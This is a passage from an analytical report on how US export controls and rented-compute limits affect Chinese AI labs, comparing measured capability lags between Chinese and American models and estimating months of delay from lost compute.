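A model as large as GLM-5.5 would also benefit from chips like the H20. At 8 bits per parameter, its weights alone would fill the memory of 32 ordinary H20s. Z.AI has partly opened a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). If the remote-access rule could still delay GLM-5.5 by months, that data centre evidently can't yet do everything Z.AI needs.

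Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K3 came out around the middle of 2026, so K4 would come out in about mid-2027 instead of around the start of 2027.

The prediction implies that Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips. If computing takes up the whole six months, doubling the interval to twelve months means losing half the computing power. If two of the six months go on work that more chips wouldn't speed up, such as designing the model and collecting data, the other four months of computing would have to stretch to ten, which means a loss of 60%. Such a loss is plausible if Moonshot trains its models on rented hardware, as Constantin says.

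However, Moonshot may not lose all its computing capacity. It is trying to rent more in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The rule also applies in Europe, but it allows data centres that are below the threshold or have a licence. A doubled interval is therefore closer to Moonshot's worst case than to a forecast. Nobody outside the company can check the estimate, and the people who described it may have wanted to argue for more domestic chips or a softer rule.

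The rule limits access to inference chips and to Nvidia's best training chips. If Moonshot's next model takes a year, that will be good evidence that a large loss of computing power slows a Chinese lab, but it won't show what would have happened if Moonshot had lost only its H20s.

More inference chips would not have solved the distillation problem either. In September, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, according to Constantin. If each answer was 5,000 tokens long, they would total about 115 billion tokens. At the speed Ant Group measured for DeepSeek-R1, 1,000 H20s could generate that much text in about two days. Moonshot could easily spare that much hardware, but it would have trouble replacing the quality of Claude's answers. It has reportedly started distilling Google and Meta models instead.

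### Tencent on training and inference

On Tencent's earnings call of 18 November, Martin Lau said that Chinese companies now had less access to advanced computing power, whether they rented it or built it overseas, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). He said this would affect training, so the next Hunyuan model might take longer, but that Tencent's models were efficient enough for the domestic supply chain to be "fully capable of supporting" inference.

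If Lau is right, Tencent is constrained more by training capacity than by inference capacity. It can replace lost inference chips with Chinese ones, but it can't yet replace lost training chips without delaying its next model. A ban on the H200 or on rented B300s would then be more likely to cause a delay than a ban on the H20, which Chinese chips could replace for inference.

Mitchell gave some support for the claim about inference, saying that over the past year domestic chips had come to produce far more tokens than Tencent expected. They could already run an efficient model like Hy4 flash, a cheaper version of Hy4. 卫夕指北 quotes Mitchell as saying that this took a surprisingly limited number of chips, which fits the 910C's strong results on DeepSeek-R1 with short contexts.

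But the word "fully" may be too strong. According to 钛媒体's report on the same call, *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026), Lau said only that domestic suppliers would gradually take part in inference over the long term. If this wording is accurate, Tencent still needs foreign chips for much of its inference, and losing access to H20s would matter more.

Tencent also has reasons to reassure investors about inference. It sells cloud services and has a fast-growing AI product for office work, and both would suffer if customers expected a shortage. When Lau last gave this kind of assurance, in May 2025, he said Tencent had enough chips to train several more generations of models, but fifteen months later Tong wrote that a serious shortage was slowing training.

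Lau's admission about training is more believable, since investors don't like to hear that a flagship product will be late. But it is still only a prediction, and it would give Tencent an excuse if the model is late for other reasons. Lau gave no date. Tencent released the Hy3 preview in late April and the Hy4 preview four months later. At that pace, a preview of the next generation would be due in late December.

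Tencent's next Hunyuan model will also be harder to make, so it would probably take longer than Hy4 even with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. In late November, the Hunyuan team said it was aiming for a much bigger model and investing heavily in large-scale reinforcement learning, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026).

The plan for reinforcement learning also complicates Lau's distinction. Executives usually count reinforcement learning as training, but generating its rollouts is inference. If Tencent generates them on the same Nvidia chips it uses to update the model, part of its "training" shortage is a shortage of inference capacity.

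Suppose a reinforcement learning run takes 100 days on Tencent's Nvidia chips, with 70 days spent generating rollouts and 30 updating the model. If Tencent lost half of those chips, the run would take 200 days. But if domestic chips generated all the rollouts fast enough to keep up with the updates, the remaining Nvidia chips would only have to update the model, and the run would take 60 days, 40 fewer than before the loss.

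So if domestic chips could support every kind of inference, losing half the Nvidia chips wouldn't have to slow reinforcement learning. Lau expects a delay anyway. One possible reason is that pretraining a much bigger model is the bottleneck, in which case H20s would help very little. Another is that Tencent has enough domestic chips for its customers but not for millions of long rollouts as well. It might also lack the software to generate rollouts on Chinese chips while it updates the model on Nvidia's. In either of the last two cases, H20s could shorten the delay, because they can generate rollouts and run Nvidia's software.

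Lau's statement supports the view that training capacity is the tighter constraint only if "training" mostly means pretraining and updates. Tencent hasn't published how its training capacity is split.

Tencent recently began to offer outside customers more of its computing power, and its revenue from renting out chips rose by more than 30% in a quarter, according to 卫夕指北. This doesn't show whether Lau's distinction is right either. The distinction makes more sense if the rented chips are mostly good for inference, because renting them out then takes much less away from Tencent's research. If they are good for training, Tencent is choosing revenue over research while warning of a delayed model.

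### Alibaba's cloud and its own chips

Alibaba held its earnings call a day after Tencent and gave a less favourable outlook for inference. Its cloud revenue had grown by 53% in a year. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, gave a growth target of 30 to 45% and said that the new rule would affect next year's products and services, according to 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026). Alibaba might also reduce its long-term plan for 20 gigawatts of data centres. Wu said that demand for computing power still exceeded supply.

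If cloud revenue grew by 30 to 45% in a year instead of 53%, it would be 5 to 15% lower. Reports disagree about how much of that gap is new. 财新网's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026) described the 30 to 45% target as a reduction caused by chip controls, while Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) wrote that the target "remains" at that level. According to 凤凰网, analysts at the Japanese brokerage Mizuho called the effect a delay and thought scarcity might even support Alibaba's prices.

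Cloud revenue mainly measures deployment, so slower growth doesn't mean that Alibaba's Qwen models will be late. But it does cast doubt on whether Chinese chips can already meet the country's demand for inference. If they could, Alibaba could buy more of them and keep growing. Mitchell, by contrast, said Tencent's cloud business had seen no harm so far, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026).

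Alibaba was more optimistic than Tencent about training. Wu said the company was already using chips from T-Head, its own chip unit, to train the next generation of Qwen, and expected the chips to support training at the largest scale by the first quarter of 2027. T-Head's next chip, the V900, is due to go on sale in the same quarter (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*).

If Wu is right, at least one Chinese company will soon be able to replace the foreign training chips that Lau thinks Tencent will miss. One reason for doubt is that DeepSeek reportedly failed to train R2 on Huawei's chips. Another is that T-Head has filed confidentially to list its shares, which gives Alibaba a reason to praise T-Head's products. Wu also didn't say how much of the training T-Head's chips were doing, so they could be handling rollouts or smaller experiments while Nvidia's chips do the rest.

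Wu also said that T-Head's flagship chips will go first to Alibaba's model development and a few close partners, while Alibaba will buy a wider range of chips, including other Chinese ones, for inference. This is unusually direct evidence that a large Chinese developer intends to protect model development when chips are scarce. If so, extra H20s would go mostly to Alibaba's cloud customers, and a ban on them would probably reduce cloud revenue before it delayed Qwen.

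## The measured gap between Chinese and American models

If a shortage of chips slows Chinese developers, they should eventually fall further behind American ones. In the first half of 2026, most broad tests put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, down from 14 months in the spring of 2024. But the figure depends heavily on which benchmarks are used and what counts as catching up. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was two months behind by one measure and eight months behind by another.

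### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures China's lag on each day as the time since the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model available that day. From 2023 to the end of 2025, this lag averaged seven months. It was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and four months at its shortest. By December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which came out in April, so the lag was about eight months.

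For January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared closed models with the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The leading open-weight models were Chinese and were four months behind on average. That estimate counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the gap is about seven months of progress.

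The leading Chinese developers had very similar scores. Among models released in April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max 150.2 and Z.AI's GLM-5.1 149.9, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. In November, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index, according to *Our latest work*, so these figures may shift a little.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, uses a statistical method from school exams. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

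chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

By this method, CAISI (2026) found V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. GPT-5.5, released a day before V4-Pro, was 460 points ahead on CAISI's scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If V4-Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

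On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4-Pro had appeared to be only two months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and included two with unpublished questions. One of these is PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language. V4-Pro scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, the scores were much closer, at 74% and 81%.

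*How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can train on problems that resemble a public test, which raises the score more than it improves the model. American developers can do this too, but Epoch AI thinks the developers of open models plausibly do it more.

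Three other measures give mostly shorter lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, matches each leading open model to the earliest closed model with the same score on the intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The lag between them fell from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to 2–3.5 months in June 2026.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (SemiAnalysis, 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the first reliable agent. These times show how fast a particular advance spreads. They can shrink while the lag behind the best closed models stays the same, because American developers have usually released better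 models by the time the first one is matched.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only cyber skills, reports that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

| Chinese model | Measure | Level with | Lag (months) |
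|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | GPT-5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | SemiAnalysis, agent tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, long cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 |
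| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |

CAISI's figures deserve the most weight as a measure of general ability because its tests cover five fields and include private questions. The lag was about the same later in the year, at least in narrower fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in September on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, and a lag of six to seven months in cyber for GLM-5.3 in October.

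### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and some observers thought it had nearly caught up with American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on Arena's text leaderboard. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, K3 may even have outscored Fable 5, which was released only 37 days earlier.

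Other evidence suggests a longer lag. K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind, and probably six.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 far behind the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack. The best American models did so in 20 on average. Cybersecurity is only one field, and Moonshot may not have made it a priority, but the result is hard to reconcile with a lag of 37 days.

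### Equal budgets and long tasks

CAISI ran V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 on rented Nvidia chips, so a shortage of chips for serving customers in China couldn't have lowered their scores. Such a shortage could only have affected the models earlier, by limiting the rollouts and experiments used to develop them. CAISI also gave Chinese and American models the same token budgets on agent tasks. If a lack of inference compute had held back development, the Chinese models should have done worst on long tasks, because training for those takes the longest rollouts.

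Chinese models were somewhat further behind on a long cyber task than on short ones. UK AISI's long test is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, and overall got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. That put it seven months behind, compared with four months on short cyber tasks. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

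But UK AISI treats the long test as weaker evidence, because it has fewer tasks of this kind. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it plans badly over long periods or because it lacks a skill needed for one step. If a skill is missing, more training on long tasks might not help much.

UK AISI compared the models on short tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then again with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks. The Chinese models were level with the same American ones both times.

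Chinese and American models score almost the same on competition mathematics, where they write very long chains of reasoning. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, V4-Pro scored 96 to 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100%. Tests can't measure much of a difference when scores are this close to the maximum, but these results suggest that Chinese labs had enough inference compute to train for this kind of work. The gap was much larger on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, where V4-Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI used private questions for that test, so the larger gap could come from the type of reasoning or from how well developers had prepared for the public tests.

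Mowshowitz judged that K3 was closer to the frontier in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, than in pretraining. If that is right, K3 was furthest behind in pretraining, the stage for which inference chips are least useful. This is one writer's impression rather than a measurement, but it agrees with DeepSeek's own explanation of V3.2's weaknesses.

METR's time horizons would be a natural way to compare models on long tasks, but METR has published few for Chinese models. It found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about level with the American frontier of late 2024. As of summer 2026, the last Chinese entry in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* was Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025.

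In *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, the forum user louismegatron used METR's older data to estimate how many attempts a Chinese model would need to match the best American one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. In most of the comparisons, two attempts were enough and together cost less than one attempt by the American model.

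This would mean that Chinese developers could make up the difference by roughly doubling their inference. But the formula treats attempts as independent, and METR's results suggest they often aren't. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts don't help on tasks the model always fails, and when an attempt does succeed, someone still has to recognise that it is the right one.

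### Cost per solved task

At list prices, Chinese models usually cost less per solved task than American ones. UK AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in each pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A Chinese model could match an American model's score by using far more inference, but it would then probably cost more per solved task.

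V4-Pro's cost per task reflects a discount DeepSeek was offering at the time. The price of stored input rose twelvefold in August. Even if the whole cost of a task had risen that much, it would have been about $3.40, roughly a quarter of the cost with Opus 4.5.

CAISI compared the cost of running V4-Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability. At DeepSeek's launch prices, V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. In September 2025, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on both cost and performance. DeepSeek therefore became more competitive on cost while almost no new H20s were reaching China.

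However, price is a poor measure of how much hardware a model needs, because American companies may charge higher margins and a Chinese company may accept losses to attract customers. Token counts favour the Chinese models less than prices do. Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot tested K3 at its highest reasoning setting, where it typically uses many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol do on similar tests. Moonshot may therefore need a lot of inference capacity to give customers the same quality as in its tests.

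### Distillation and borrowed methods

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.AI and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A lag of a few months is surprisingly short given this difference in spending. Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing of several explanations. It estimates, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce a lab's compute needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

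Part of the evidence comes from the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers:

| Model | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion parameters | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small models kept most of R1's ability in mathematics but lost much more of its ability in science. A model that relied heavily on distillation might therefore nearly match American models on mathematics tests but trail them elsewhere, as V4-Pro does in CAISI's results. This pattern doesn't prove that DeepSeek distilled an American model, because reinforcement learning also works best in mathematics.

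Epoch AI also cites Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it contributed at most a factor of six. None of this evidence measures how much a Chinese lab gained from an American model.

Chinese labs seem to have collected enough data for distillation. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to *The AI Loophole*.

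According to ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, the White House's science policy director accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Fable 5 but published no proof. Moonshot replied that 37 days was too short to train such a model. That is a good argument that Moonshot didn't train K3 from scratch on Fable 5's answers, but it could still have used them at the end of training. Even a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token could train on 4 billion tokens in about 1,700 H800 chip-hours, or less than four hours on 500 chips.

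The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weak cyber results. This is possible, but Moonshot might also have trained K3 less in that field.

Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* predicts that American companies' new barriers will make distillation slower and more expensive but won't end it. If Epoch AI is right about how much compute distillation saves, a lab that lost all access to American models' answers might need several times as much compute to reach the same level. That would be a much bigger setback than losing the 4 to 23% of inference capacity that a ban on H20s might remove.

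Barriers to distillation also make inference chips more valuable to Chinese labs. A lab that can't copy a strong model's solutions has to find more of them through its own reinforcement learning, which requires generating more rollouts. A chip ban would therefore probably do more damage once distillation is difficult than it would have in 2025.

Chinese labs also learn from American methods. R1 followed o1 by only four months, and Epoch AI speculatively estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute. But Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run. MiniMax and Z.AI also spent much more compute on experiments than on their final runs, so they evidently couldn't copy everything. This supports Lin and Heim's argument that a chip shortage would hurt a lab's experiments.

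### Why the trend can't settle the question

Published comparisons use release dates, but American labs often finish their models months earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic finished training the underlying model, Mythos, in mid-February. If Chinese labs release their models sooner after training, the true lag is longer than the measured one. These two cases don't suggest that American delays have grown, so longer delays are unlikely to explain why the measured lag has fallen since 2024.

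The measures also differ on whether the gap has narrowed recently. The Artificial Analysis index and UK AISI's cyber tests show it narrowing since 2025. *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest gap in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Z.AI's Tang Jie has said the gap may be widening.

Even a clear trend in the gap would be weak evidence of how restricting inference chips affects it. The cyber lag measured by UK AISI shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while almost no new H20s were reaching China. Distillation, better software, rented chips and smuggled chips could all have reduced the lag over that period, and it might have fallen faster with more H20s.

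Epoch AI attributes the fairly stable lag to the ratio of American to Chinese compute, which probably hasn't changed much either. That would support the view that total compute matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of training chips from that of inference chips. Nor can anyone observe how China would have done without the export controls.

A wider gap in 2027 would be as hard to interpret as GLM-5.5's delay, because the remote-access rule and the barriers to distillation could contribute to both.

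## Estimates of how long a restriction would delay progress

Most published forecasts predict how much more computing power the United States will have than China but don't convert that advantage into months, so any estimate of the delay to Chinese models has to be calculated. A simple formula can do this. With reasonable inputs, a ban on the H20 alone would delay Chinese developers by between a few days and two months, and losing half of all their compute would delay them by about three months. Both figures would be higher if having less compute also slowed developers' search for better methods.

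### Forecasts of the compute ratio

The most detailed forecast is the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which considers exports of the B30A, a planned version of Nvidia's B300 for the Chinese market with half the performance at about half the price. The institute assumed that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, that the United States would get three-quarters of those not sold to China, and that Chinese companies would make the equivalent of 167,000. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain about 31 times as much AI computing power as China that year (0.75 × 6.89 million ÷ 167,000).

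| Scenario for 2026 | American advantage in chips made that year |
|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 times |
| No exports, but China smuggles in 4% of American chips | 11 to 12 times |
| China buys B30As equal to 26% of Nvidia's planned output | about 4 times |
| All American chipmakers sell freely | China ahead by 1.1 times |

The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) makes the same calculation for the H200. Unlimited sales would cut the American advantage from 21 times to between 1.3 and 4 times, depending mainly on how many chips China bought. If American companies made full use of 4-bit arithmetic, which the newest Nvidia chips support but Hopper chips don't, the advantage would fall from 49 times to between 2.1 and 6.7 times.

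Neither study has a scenario for the H20, but the Blackwell figures allow a rough one. A B300 has about 25 times the H20's rated arithmetic speed but only twice its memory bandwidth. If China bought the 1.3 million H20s that its companies ordered in 2025, the American advantage would fall from 31 times to about 24 measured by arithmetic speed, and from about 15 times to 5 measured by bandwidth. (This treats all American output as B300s and all Chinese output as Ascend 910Cs.) So even a forecast of the ratio depends on whether chips are compared by arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth.

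These ratios exaggerate the American lead because they count only one year's production. Chinese companies also have older chips and rent others abroad. Rhodium Group, which counted what Chinese companies could use, put the American advantage in 2027 at about 6 times, or 12 times if Washington closed every route. The IFP also underestimated Huawei's output. The forecasts it collected for 2026 ranged from 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, while Epoch AI's later estimate is about 230,000. Using Epoch's figure would reduce the ratio of 31 to about 22.

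Sales to China might also reduce the American supply of chips. The IFP estimated in 2026 that if memory makers can't expand production, every 100,000 H200s made for China would displace about 75,000 B200s, which together can do 1.7 times as much arithmetic as the H200s.

In the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, McGuire comes closer to a time estimate, writing that three million H200s would give China "at least a two-to-three-year boost". That is how long Chinese factories would need to reach the same annual output. Chinese models wouldn't necessarily arrive two or three years sooner, because labs can also improve by finding better methods.

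### From lost compute to lost months

The formula uses effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains as physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If a new method lets a lab reach its old results with a third of the chips, the lab's effective compute has tripled.

Suppose a lab's effective compute grows by a factor of G every year, and a restriction permanently removes a share s of its chips. At every date, the lab has 1 − s of what it would have had. It therefore reaches each level of capability late, by the time it needs to grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s):

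delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln G

A lab that loses half its compute has to double what remains. If G is 12, doubling takes 3.3 months. A lab that loses a quarter has to grow by a third, which takes 1.4 months. In this simple version, the lab stays that far behind its original schedule.

The figure of 12 comes from multiplying about 4 for hardware by 3 for methods. McGuire reports that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that methods improve about 3-fold a year. It starts from the 5- to 10-fold annual fall in the price of a given benchmark score. It then uses only open models, to limit the effect of changing profit margins, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a fixed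 result halved every eight months, which is 2.8-fold a year, and Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the gain was 4-fold a year.

Neither part of the 12 fits China well in late 2026. China's supply, measured by arithmetic speed, grew only about 1.5-fold during the year, though the earlier counts behind that figure leave out any growth in renting. By contrast, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, according to Epoch AI.

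Methods, however, seem to be improving more than 3-fold a year. METR's assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before. Doubling the speed squares the annual factor, so 3-fold becomes 9-fold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) mentions rumours of 10-fold gains a year inside AI companies.

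OpenAI's pretraining results have also been improving faster. The company published how well 13 of its base models predict unseen text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the error measure fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. This speed-up doesn't translate directly into G, because some of the improvement may come from larger training runs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the test set is small, that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and that the measure ignores everything after pretraining.

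A follower may improve faster still, because it is reaching levels that others have already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute that any model had used to reach each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index. The compute needed for a given score fell about 60-fold a year, halving every two months. The result depends on subjective weights for the scores. It may also include the benefit of distillation, since counting only a model's own training compute leaves out the compute used to train any stronger model it learned from.

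The table applies the formula to a loss of 4 to 23% of inference capacity, which a ban on H20s might cause, and to a loss of half of all compute.

| Yearly growth in chips × methods | G | 4% lost | 23% lost | 50% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 3 | 4.5 | 10 days | 2.1 months | 5.5 months |
| 4 × 3 | 12 | 6 days | 1.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 1.5 × 10 | 15 | 6 days | 1.2 months | 3.1 months |
| 1.5 × 60 | 90 | 3 days | 0.7 months | 1.8 months |

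The third row is probably the best current guess for China. Its G is close to the original 12 because slower growth in chips and faster growth in methods roughly cancel. The delay isn't very sensitive to G, since raising G from 12 to 90 cuts it by less than half. At a G of 15, even losing McGuire's three million H200s, which would have made up about 40% of China's compute at the end of 2026, would delay progress by only a little over two months.

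A shorter delay can cause just as large a loss of capability when progress is faster, because more progress is lost per month. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a formal model of two countries that agree to pause AI development, shows a similar relationship between time and progress. If compute keeps growing during the pause, the trailing country needs less and less time to close a fixed gap by cheating.

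### Forecasts that already come in months

With a G of 15, the formula gives a lag of about eight months for a six-fold American advantage, close to the average lag of seven months between the two countries in Epoch AI's data. Some of this agreement may be luck, because distillation shortens the lag and the formula doesn't account for how either country divides its chips among companies.

*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that the United States had five times China's compute but predicted that China would lag by only three to six months through 2028. It assumed that, starting in 2026, China would pool two-thirds of its chips in one national project while American chips stayed spread across several projects. The leading American project would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one, which works out to a lag of two or three months.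 In late 2026, however, China's best models still came from several competing companies, which by the group's own reasoning should make the lag longer.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) forecasts the longest lead, 12 to 24 months, if the United States tightens chip controls and stops distillation. It cites a study that estimates an American advantage of about 11 times under stricter controls. That is worth 10 or 11 months under the formula, so the rest of the lead would have to come from blocking distillation or from effects that build up over time. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and has lobbied for these policies, so its forecast needs more support than one from a disinterested source.

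All three figures are lags, not delays caused by a restriction. Rhodium Group's scenario is easier to use because it compares two policies. Halving China's supply would raise a 6-fold advantage to 12-fold and add about three months to the lag.

### How far better methods depend on compute

The main reason to expect longer delays is that labs need compute to find better methods. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its compute for research, not for training or running its public models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). If a restriction cuts research, methods improve more slowly and the delay grows every year. Suppose Chinese labs improve their methods 10-fold a year, and a shortage makes that progress 10% slower. After a year, their methods would be behind by a further factor of 1.26, which adds about a month at a G of 15. After three years, the added delay would be three months, more than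 twice the 1.2 months from losing 23% of their chips.

Researchers disagree about how much a chip shortage slows algorithmic research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues 36 innovations and estimates the compute used to develop each. Eight H100s would have been enough for half of them. The paper concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, since any serious lab has far more than eight chips.

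However, that count gives a minor improvement the same weight as a major one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that the most important advances tend to be compute-dependent, meaning they help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Its sample is small and covers only language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose value rises with scale: the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. On this view, methods seemed to improve steadily largely because companies kept using more compute.

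These findings are compatible because a lab can discover a method on a few chips, or read about it, and still need a large training run to get the full benefit. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design saves 10% of the compute in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. In that case, a lab that lost half its chips would lose slightly more than half its effective compute, and its delay would be about 11% longer than if the efficiency gain were the same at every scale.

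The delay would be much longer in the extreme case where methods improve only because compute grows, since China could then recover from a loss only by adding chips. Losing half its compute would delay China by 5.9 months if compute grew 4.1-fold a year, and by about 20 months at its recent rate of 1.5-fold. Reality is probably far from this extreme. The compute needed to match an existing model has been falling quickly, so labs evidently keep finding methods that work at a smaller scale.

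The AI Futures Project takes a middle position. In its model, 1,000 times as many excellent researchers speed up progress only 25-fold, because they have to share the same chips for their experiments. That suggests a chip shortage would slow research considerably, though the estimate comes from a model of future AI researchers, not from data on Chinese labs.

Chinese labs can also use methods discovered elsewhere. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release with little public information. Just knowing that something is possible can persuade a lab to work on it. If half of a lab's new methods come from elsewhere, a shortage slows only the other half, so the extra delay in the example above grows by two weeks a year instead of a month.

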